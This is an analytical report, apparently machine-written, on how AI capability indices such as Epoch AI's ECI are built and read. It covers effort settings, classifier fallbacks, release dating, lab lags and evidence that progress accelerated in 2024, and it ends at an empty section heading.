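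Whether models have one general capability matters most for predictions. If they do, a rising index suggests that they are also improving at tasks nobody has tested. Otherwise, it suggests this only for the untested tasks that labs are working on.

### Humans on the same scale

A single scale works much less well when it includes people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* describes an attempt to add groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if each group were a model. With all the benchmarks included, the average human came out as more capable than experts with PhDs.

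This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Most of the average humans' scores came from puzzles and common-sense questions, which are easy for people but had been hard for models. The method estimates difficulty mainly from models' performance, so these scores raised the average humans' rating a lot. Highly educated people had mostly taken difficult science tests, and those working outside their own field scored only 22% on GPQA Diamond.

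To fix the order, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people. The average human then scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, and experts in the relevant field 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores apply only to the remaining technical and scientific tests. The sensible order also doesn't show that one scale suits both people and models, because the lab got it by removing the tests that disrupted it.

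Missing data caused part of the problem. When the researchers kept all the benchmarks but assumed that experts would get full marks on the easiest ones, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. Even in the main analysis, most groups had only two to four results. The "top performer" level, for example, combines the results of a leading player of a geography game and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

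The group went on to build a version of the ECI with four abilities instead of one. In this version,

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(difficulty − (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄)))

where a₁ to a₄ are the abilities of the person or model, w₁ to w₄ are the weights of those abilities on the benchmark, and g is the score that guessing would earn. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, but only on benchmarks that give it enough weight.

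The group named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most. By late summer 2026, the best models compared with people as follows:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
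| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, since nobody had run these tests on the best models |

This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the group assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on agentic capabilities. The evidence that describing people and models takes more than one scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that it takes exactly these four.

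### When tests disagree about the order

If models have different strengths, their order can depend on how an index combines the tests. Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 |

One way to rank AI models is by majority, putting one model above another if it wins on more tests. Suppose models A, B and C are tested on coding, mathematics and images. A beats B on coding and images, B beats C on coding and mathematics, and C beats A on mathematics and images. A then ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, so no model comes first.

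Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found real cases of this. They compared three models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and length of output, with shorter output counting as better. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures.

Such circles are common only when the measures conflict. Gordienko and colleagues found practically none with three measures of accuracy, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, about 19% of the rankings were inconsistent. A strong common factor therefore makes circles rare, because most tests then rank the models in the same order.

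The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1950. For three or more models and at least two tests, no method of turning the tests' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of test results.
- If every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test always decides the overall order.
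- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two, whatever other models are in the comparison.

Methods that count wins usually break the last condition. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tasks, where the first two models tie with ten wins each. The paper then adds a fourth model, which loses to the second on all nine tasks but to the first on only six. The second model now leads the first by 19 wins to 16, although the results among the original three have not changed.

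Arrow's theorem does not apply to the Intelligence Index or the ECI, because both use the size of the scores as well as their order. A simple average of the scores in the table puts C first with 70, then B with 66.7 and A with 63.3. The theorem also requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, while real tests mostly agree. Gordienko and colleagues identify several patterns of partial agreement under which majority ranking is always consistent. The theorem still allows one model to be better than another. If A led on every test, any reasonable method would put it first.

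Averages have a different weakness in that they treat a point on one test as comparable to a point on another. Suppose an index gives coding a weight of 60% and the other two tests 20% each, so that model A scores 70, B scores 68 and C scores 66. If half the coding questions turn out to be faulty and no model can earn marks on them, the coding scores fall to 40, 35 and 30. Every test still ranks the models in the same order, but the index scores become 46 for A, 47 for B and 48 for C, which reverses the overall order.

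Zhang and Hardt measured this kind of instability in 18 collections of tests. For collections that average scores, they added random errors to the answer keys, and for collections that count wins, they added weaker models. The more the tests in a collection disagreed about the order of the models, the more these irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking. They searched for the most disruptive changes, so ordinary revisions should usually alter the ranking less.

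An index maker therefore has to compromise on how varied the tests are. A set of similar tests gives a stable ranking but shows little more than one of them would alone. Adding different kinds of tests covers more of what models can do, but it also makes the ranking depend more on how the maker scales and weights them.

### Profiles and domain scores

Publishing separate scores for different skills alongside the total can reduce these problems. Readers can then give more weight to the skills they need. Zhu also recommends reporting benchmarks separately, but accepts that a single index captures most of the differences between models.

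Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To calculate the mathematics score, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics results alone. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

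Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models scored higher in software engineering than on the general index. They scored lower in mathematics, but the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. A lab's specialization can evidently fade, so a pattern in its older models may not hold for its next one.

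Domain scores have limits. A model needs only two suitable benchmarks in a domain to get a score, so chance and the choice of tests matter more than they do for the general index. Epoch AI also scales the mathematics and software engineering scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI, so they can't show whether models are improving faster in one domain than in the other. Cybersecurity needed 34 extra benchmarks because the general index included almost no cybersecurity tests. A model could therefore become much better at hacking with little direct effect on its general score.

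A profile also leaves the reader to decide which model is best overall. Gordienko and colleagues suggest giving a full ranking only if the tests support one. If they don't, a tester can name a model that beats each of the others in most comparisons. If there is no such model, the tester can publish a shortlist of models that each beat everything outside the list. Gordienko and colleagues tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

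## Which version of a model is scored, and what is its date?

The same model name can refer to several configurations and several dates. Testers score a configuration, which is a model together with its settings, its tools and any other model that stands in for it, and one model's configurations can have very different scores. A model's date can mean the day training ended, the day the public could first use it, or one of several days in between.

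A single name can cover more than one version of a model. Epoch AI lists two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, with ECI scores of 126 and 122. Globaia's score of 122 for GPT-4 may be for the June version. If so, refitting does not explain the whole drop from the paper's 125.

### One model at five effort settings

Most current models are reasoning models with an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's scores at five effort settings on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Output tokens are the short pieces of text a model writes, including its reasoning.

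| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |

Astra scores ten points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 at max effort and four points below it at low effort. This 14-point difference between effort levels is larger than the 12 points that separated Claude Opus 5.5 from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

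Astra's default setting is medium, which scores 52, but Artificial Analysis' summary of the model leads with 57, the score at max. Moving from xhigh to max adds two points and doubles the time per task.

### The software around the model

The surrounding software determines which tools a model can use, how much of their output it sees and when it has to stop. AA-Briefcase, for example, gives every model one tool for running code and no internet connection, so skill at searching the web doesn't improve a model's score.

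Changing the software does little harm to a comparison if it affects all the models equally. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 both in Codex and in the Intelligence Index's simpler software.

METR compared its two testing programs, Vivaria and Inspect, on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's with Vivaria and 2.1 times as long with Inspect. Chance may account for some of the difference between these ratios, but the choice of program clearly affected the two models differently.

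### Whose score did Claude Fable 5 get?

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on version 4.1 of its index, with 60 points. The score was listed "with Opus 4.8 fallback", so part of it came from a second, weaker model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are programs that screen requests for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request the classifiers flagged. Developers who connected their own programs to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback.

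Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The model scored 64.9 on version 4.0 of the index, nearly five points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. It handled 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam and 2% in GDPval-AA.

Without the fallback, those tasks would have gone unanswered. Opus 4.8 scored 61 on that version of the index. If the flagged tasks were typical, losing them would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 0.08 × 61 = 4.9 points, which was its whole lead over GPT-5.5. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because the classifiers rarely interrupted the office work in GDPval-AA. Still, Artificial Analysis says in its methodology that blocked questions have no material effect on scores, which would have been hard to defend for Fable 5 without a fallback.

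Letting the unrestricted model answer the flagged questions would have mattered much less. Fable 5 scored about seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. If it had kept that advantage on the flagged 9% of questions, its score would have risen by only about 0.6 points.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes the different choices other testers made. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback and one that counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures barely lowered Fable 5's overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from 2nd place to 94th.

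On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on the flagged tasks, where Opus 4.8 stepped in. The difference does not show exactly how much the switch lowered the pass rate, because the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

The 60 points are best understood as the score of a service that combines Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. They measure what users of Anthropic's apps could get, but not what Mythos 5 could do or what a developer would have received without the fallback.

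The service can also change under the same name. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers, and its apps send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model. By September, the successor Fable 5.1 could pass requests to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback supplied about 4% of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1. This figure is not directly comparable with the 8% from June, which was a share of tasks.

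### Separate scores, best scores and equal costs

Artificial Analysis scores each effort setting separately. Readers can look up the setting they would use, but separate scores don't establish which setting to compare with an older model that had no effort settings. GPT-6 Astra has five scores, so its measured progress over such a model can differ by 14 points depending on which score a reader picks.

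According to its *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI gives each model a single score, based on the model's highest result on each benchmark across effort settings and providers. It combines only versions with the same name and release date. Epoch adopted this rule in early 2026. Before that, Mordi reports, it scored configurations separately, so models with several configurations counted several times.

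As a result, a setting can be listed with a score that does not reflect that setting's performance. In a data table from Epoch AI, for example, GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.63 at both its low and xhigh settings.

A model's best result does not always come from its highest setting. Fable 5 got its best result on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort instead of max. An ECI score can therefore combine results from different settings, and it may be higher than any single setting would earn. Anthropic avoids this in its internal version of the ECI by fitting each configuration as a separate model and using the highest-scoring one for the trend, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

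Scoring each model at its best setting slightly favors new models with several settings over old models with only one, because the highest of several results tends to be a lucky one. Suppose a model has five equally good settings, and each result has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average, whereas a single result would have no such bias. The effect is usually smaller in practice because some settings are better than others.

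A bigger issue is that new models can spend far more time on each question. Scores obtained this way show what the best available system can do, but they overstate how much models have improved at a given cost.

Comparing models at equal cost deals with this directly. The table uses version 4.3.2 results from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* and gives the average cost per task in brackets.

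| Effort | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 ($2.37) | 39 ($1.10) |
| Medium | 49 ($2.98) | 45 ($2.19) |
| High | 51 ($3.91) | 48 ($3.61) |
| Xhigh | 53 ($5.98) | 50 ($4.88) |
| Max | 53 ($7.63) | 51 ($5.86) |

At low effort, Fable 5.1 scores eight points higher than Opus 5 but costs more than twice as much. Opus 5 at medium effort costs about the same as Fable 5.1 at low effort and scores only two points lower. Effort settings with the same name are evidently not equivalent, even between models from the same company.

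Comparing models at equal cost can also separate two that have the same score. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at max effort in September, but Astra cost $3.26 per task. Judging by its results at medium and high effort, Fable 5.1 would score about 50 at that price, three points below Astra.

In principle, this method works fairly well for an old model with no effort settings, because it has one cost and the tester can look for a new model's setting that matches it. Often there may be no match, because a model that answers without long reasoning may be cheaper than any setting of a current one. Costs also vary widely between models. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task and GPT-5.5 at xhigh cost $0.99. Another limitation is that Artificial Analysis introduced cost per task only in June 2026.

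Costs change with prices and with the tests. Astra's average cost at max effort rose from $3.26 on version 4.3 of the index to $6.24 on version 5, so equal-cost comparisons, like comparisons of scores, have to use a single version.

### Missing, estimated and selected results

Once a company withdraws a closed model, outside testers can't run new tests on it to fill gaps like the missing old scores in version 5.0. Most of the old models that can still be tested are open-weight, and these were usually behind the frontier of their day, so new tests provide little evidence of how good the old frontier was.

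Fable 5 was already unavailable a week after its release, when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1. Artificial Analysis still listed it first, with 60 points, and named Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, as the best model that people could use. The frontier that day was therefore 60 if it includes every model ever released, or 56 if it includes only models still on sale.

Testers sometimes decline to evaluate a model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its official evaluation on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic required all users of the model to let the company keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days.

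Artificial Analysis labeled some Intelligence Index scores, mainly those for older models, as estimates pending its own evaluation. It was unclear how the company made these estimates, and its data feed did not clearly mark them. Anyone who used the feed to draw a long trend may have mixed estimates with test results. A simple check is to leave out the early models and see whether the trend changes.

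Developers also choose which of their own results to publish, and sometimes which configuration to test. Anthropic's system card gives some results for Mythos 5 and others for Fable 5, although it labels each result.

Epoch AI counters this selection by supplementing developers' reports with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks on its list itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14.

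Nearly all of those 14 are older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so any bias mostly affects early models. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, because scores that are too high make early models look better but also make the old tests look easier, which lowers the credit models get for passing them.

### Four possible dates

A model's date can be the end of its training, its first internal use, its limited release or its general release.

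Developers rarely publish the date a model's training ended. The knowledge cutoff, the latest date covered by the training data, is only the earliest that training could have ended. GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of 30 April 2026 and was released on 3 September, so its training ended between those dates.

Staff can start using a model while the developer is still working on it. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

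| Event | Date | Days before general release |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 105 |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 63 |
| General release of Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |

Anthropic's date for reaching this class of model is 63 days earlier if we count limited release instead of general release, and three and a half months earlier if we count internal use. The ECI frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year, so 63 days correspond to about 2.4 points.

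The choice can also change who held the lead. Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release but does not include the model in its list of frontier models. On that list, GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead on 23 April with 161.7, and Fable 5 passed it on 9 June with 162.5. If Mythos Preview had been on the list and had scored as high as Fable 5, Anthropic would have taken the lead on 7 April and GPT-5.5 Pro would never have held it.

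That assumption is uncertain because Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models. Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks, but a preview that scored just one ECI point below Fable 5 would still have lost the lead to GPT-5.5 Pro in April. The June date also depends on which edition of Epoch's data is used. In another edition, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Fable 5 scores 161.0, so Fable 5 never takes the lead.

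A model can also be dated by its public announcement. Epoch AI lists o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. By release dates, o1 led the ECI for more than three months from 17 December 2024. If o3 counted from its publication date, o1's lead would have lasted three days. But Epoch scored the April version of o3, so the score does not prove that OpenAI had an equally good model in December.

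## Can an index show how far apart labs are and whether progress is speeding up?

An index can show roughly how many months apart labs are, and the ECI gives good evidence that progress sped up in 2024. But how many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast the frontier was moving, and a faster rise in scores means faster progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

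### From points to months

The simplest way to turn a gap into time is to divide it by the frontier's yearly gain:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

A gap of 5 ECI points equals a lag of about 7 months when the frontier advances 8.3 points a year, as it did before the spring of 2024, and 4 months when it advances 15 points a year. A lab's lag in months can therefore fall by almost half just because the leaders have sped up, even if the lab stays the same number of points behind.

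A lab that is 4 months behind the leaders will never catch up if it improves at the same pace as they do, so the lag does not show how long catching up will take.

The alternative is to count the days between the release of the first frontier model that scored at least as high as the follower and the follower's own release. The table applies both methods to the scores Epoch AI used in an analysis from September 2026, when the frontier was rising by about 14 points a year. Each gap is as of the model's release date.

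| Lab and model | ECI score | Points behind | Lag from points (months) | Lag from dates (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

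The methods agree to within a month because the frontier had risen fairly evenly since late 2024. But a lag measured from release dates changes in jumps. Grok 4.6 scored 0.3 points less than Qwen 3.8 Max and came out ten days later, yet its lag is 38 days longer. GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, scored between the two. It was the first frontier model to match Grok's score, but no frontier model matched Qwen's until GPT-5.4 Pro in March. The 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 154.6 to 158.3, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

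The methods disagree more when the top score goes unbeaten for a long time. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, GPT-4 led for 352 days until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The day before, Anthropic's best model was about 5 points behind, or 7 months at the pace of progress at the time. Counting days gives a gap of at least eleven and a half months, because GPT-4 had been above that score since its release. The 7-month figure is a better guide to how much weaker Anthropic's model was, while the day count better shows how long a rival had been selling a better model.

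The day of the comparison matters too, since a lab's lag grows by one day every day until its next release. An analysis posted on a forum in early 2026 measured the lags of eight labs against a straight trend line rising 15 points a year, instead of against the actual leader. Anthropic's lag dropped from its largest, 7.1 months, to its smallest, 1.2 months, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. OpenAI ranged from 5.7 months behind the line to 1.6 months ahead of it, and Google DeepMind from 7.2 months behind to 0.6 ahead. xAI's largest lag was 11.5 months, DeepSeek's 11.9, Mistral AI's 17.8 and Meta's 19.5. The lags in the table above are all from release days, so they show each lab at its best.

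The Intelligence Index doesn't work well for measuring how far apart labs are or whether progress is speeding up. Converting a gap in points into time requires a yearly gain measured on a single version, and no version has lasted a year. One revision of the index also widened the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 from 7 points to 13.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind range from 3 to 10 months, depending mostly on which tests are used and which model the open-weight models have to match.

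In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3 months on the ECI and an average gap of about 7 points. These figures don't match well, since 7 points equals 5.6 months at 15 points a year. The 7-point figure may be the wrong one, because Epoch AI compared the gap to the one between o3 and GPT-5, which is only about 3 points, or two and a half months.

*How far behind are open models?* used 17 separate benchmarks, with about 110 results, instead of an index. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. One would expect this difference if developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to well-known tests, but with only eight private benchmarks, it could also come from the benchmarks' subjects.

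In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis reject a single long-term scale, arguing that every benchmark is tied to the period it comes from. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each era they chose a few benchmarks, set the best result at 100 and averaged the scores. They then measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the agentic era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

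Raschka's estimates for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, from 3 December 2026, are the most recent.

| Estimate | Measured on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI, average | 3 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 |
| Raschka, Ergo | Progress Index | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
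| Cloutier and colleagues, reasoning era | Benchmarks of the era | 8.5 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agentic era | Benchmarks of the era | 4.8 and 6 |

The choice of tests changes how long open models appear to take to match the same model, o1-preview. On the benchmarks used by Cloutier and colleagues, no open model caught up until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. On the ECI, the original R1 had already passed o1-preview in January, after 4.3 months.

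This affects their main conclusion, that the time to catch up halves with every era. On the ECI, open models took 4.3 months to pass o1-preview and at most 4.8 to pass Claude Opus 4.5, so the last halving does not appear. The first era also looks different. Cloutier and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7 points and Meta's open Llama 2 70B only 39.9. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2 70B (114) is level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (113), though both scores have intervals about 12 points wide. The trend runs through three eras, each with its own tests and a starting model that the analysts picked, so it is too unreliable to extrapolate.

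All these lags are measured between release dates, but closed labs may wait longer than open labs to release a finished model. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5. If a closed lab waits 114 days and an open lab releases its model immediately, a 4-month lag between releases could be a lag of nearly 8 months between the ends of training.

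### Two measurements of the acceleration

To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record on the ECI. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 dates for the break and choosing the one that gave the smallest squared error.

The best date was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 after it, 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI then resampled the data at random and repeated the fit to get 90% intervals:

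| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

It is therefore much more certain that progress sped up than when it did or by how much. Two lines also fit better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, even after a penalty for the extra flexibility. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, so the speedup may have been gradual rather than a sharp break.

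Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the whole interval for the acceleration's date lies before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of those models. The method may explain this, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If the first reasoning models were well above the old trend, the best fit would steepen some months before their release.

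Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis allows for such a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Each line is fitted to the models that led their own group at release, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points higher, or nearly nine months of progress at the slower pace. A chart of the frontier shows that one-time gain and the steeper slope together, but only the slope helps predict later years.

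The rates of 14 and 6 points a year cover overlapping periods. The slower line, for non-reasoning models, continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when labs were already moving their effort to reasoning models, so 6 points a year may understate what non-reasoning models could have achieved. The classification is also rough, since Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curve shapes on four measures by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. The check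 also included a version with daily values filled in between releases, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

The fourth measure, built from the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. WeirdML also gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions labs train for. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

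### Are the scores of November 2026 above the trend?

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 174 on the ECI. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, which ends with Claude Fable 5 in June, predicts 168 for mid-November and 174 for about April 2027. The new models were therefore about five months ahead of the trend.

The two scores are unusually high but not extraordinary. They are at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval for a new frontier model in mid-November, which runs from about 164.5 to 174. That interval applies to one new model, and labs released several that autumn, so it was more likely that at least one would score high.

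The measured pace depends heavily on the starting point. The frontier rose by 19 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and the new scores, by 22 when measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and by 27 from Claude Fable 5 in June. Later starting points give faster rates partly because no model released between mid-June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, which left the frontier 2 points below the trend by mid-August. The score of 174 also comes from a later refit of the index than the other scores.

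### Why equal units matter

A change of slope shows faster progress only if the scale's units are equal throughout. In this example, the models improve at a constant pace, but the index stretches everything above 120 by half:

| Year | True capability | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 135 |
| 4 | 140 | 150 |

The index rises by 10 points a year and then by 15. Fitting two lines to it would show a perfect break in year 2 and a 50% acceleration. Adding more models or using more precise tests would not correct this result.

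The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, but they don't affect the ratio of the two slopes. That ratio can be misleading if the scale is stretched more in some parts than in others.

Errors in the estimated slopes of benchmarks could make progress appear to speed up. At a slope of 0.21, going from 20% to 80% on a benchmark takes about 13 ECI points. If the fit puts that slope at 0.14, the same improvement counts as 20 points. The error would have to affect most of the benchmarks that separate recent models, but those benchmarks also have the fewest good results.

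There is no agreed unit of capability outside the tests to check an index against. METR's time horizon has a natural unit, but whether it shows acceleration still depends on the scale. If models released at equal intervals have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the horizon grows by more hours at each step, which looks like acceleration, but it also doubles each time, which looks steady. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the horizon, so equal steps are equal multiples. On that scale, progress speeds up only if the doubling time gets shorter.

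Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the time horizon's doubling time fell from 7 months to 4 in 2024, a 75% speed-up. Epoch AI's two-line method gives a smaller speed-up of 40% and dates it to October 2024. The ECI gets its units from a curve fitted to test scores, while the time horizon gets them from human working time, so a distorted scale is unlikely to have made both appear to speed up in the same year. Their agreement is the best reason to think the 2024 acceleration was real, though it is weaker evidence than it could be because both measures cover many of the same models and lean towards programming.

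### How reliable is the alarm?

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect an acceleration soon after it began. They simulated models improving steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast. The settings included 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then fitted two lines to the estimated frontier and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

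With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long. Detection also took longer if only a quarter of the models sped up, but the size of the acceleration made little difference.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

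On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast. That was just under the threshold of two, so the method would not have flagged an acceleration. Including models from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. The paper describes no simulation with a stretched scale, so its error rates account for chance but not for unequal units on the scale.

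### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses slopes like these in its safety evaluations. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it looked for a bend in its internal version of the ECI, which could be a sign that AI had begun to speed up AI research. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that evaluation, gives the results for three possible break points:

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
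|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The last ratio is not much use. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out 61 days apart, and a slope of 67.4 over that time is a rise of only 11 points. If Mythos Preview's score were 5 points too high, correcting it would lower the ratio to about 2.4. An error of that size is possible because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure the model precisely.

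All three ratios also depend on what made Mythos Preview better. A single large improvement makes the end of a line steeper even if later models return to the old pace. Anthropic accepted that the bend was real but attributed it to advances by its human researchers.

An index at least measures the models themselves, whereas Anthropic had earlier relied partly on asking its staff how much the models helped them. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that such a survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

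### METR's estimate for November 2026

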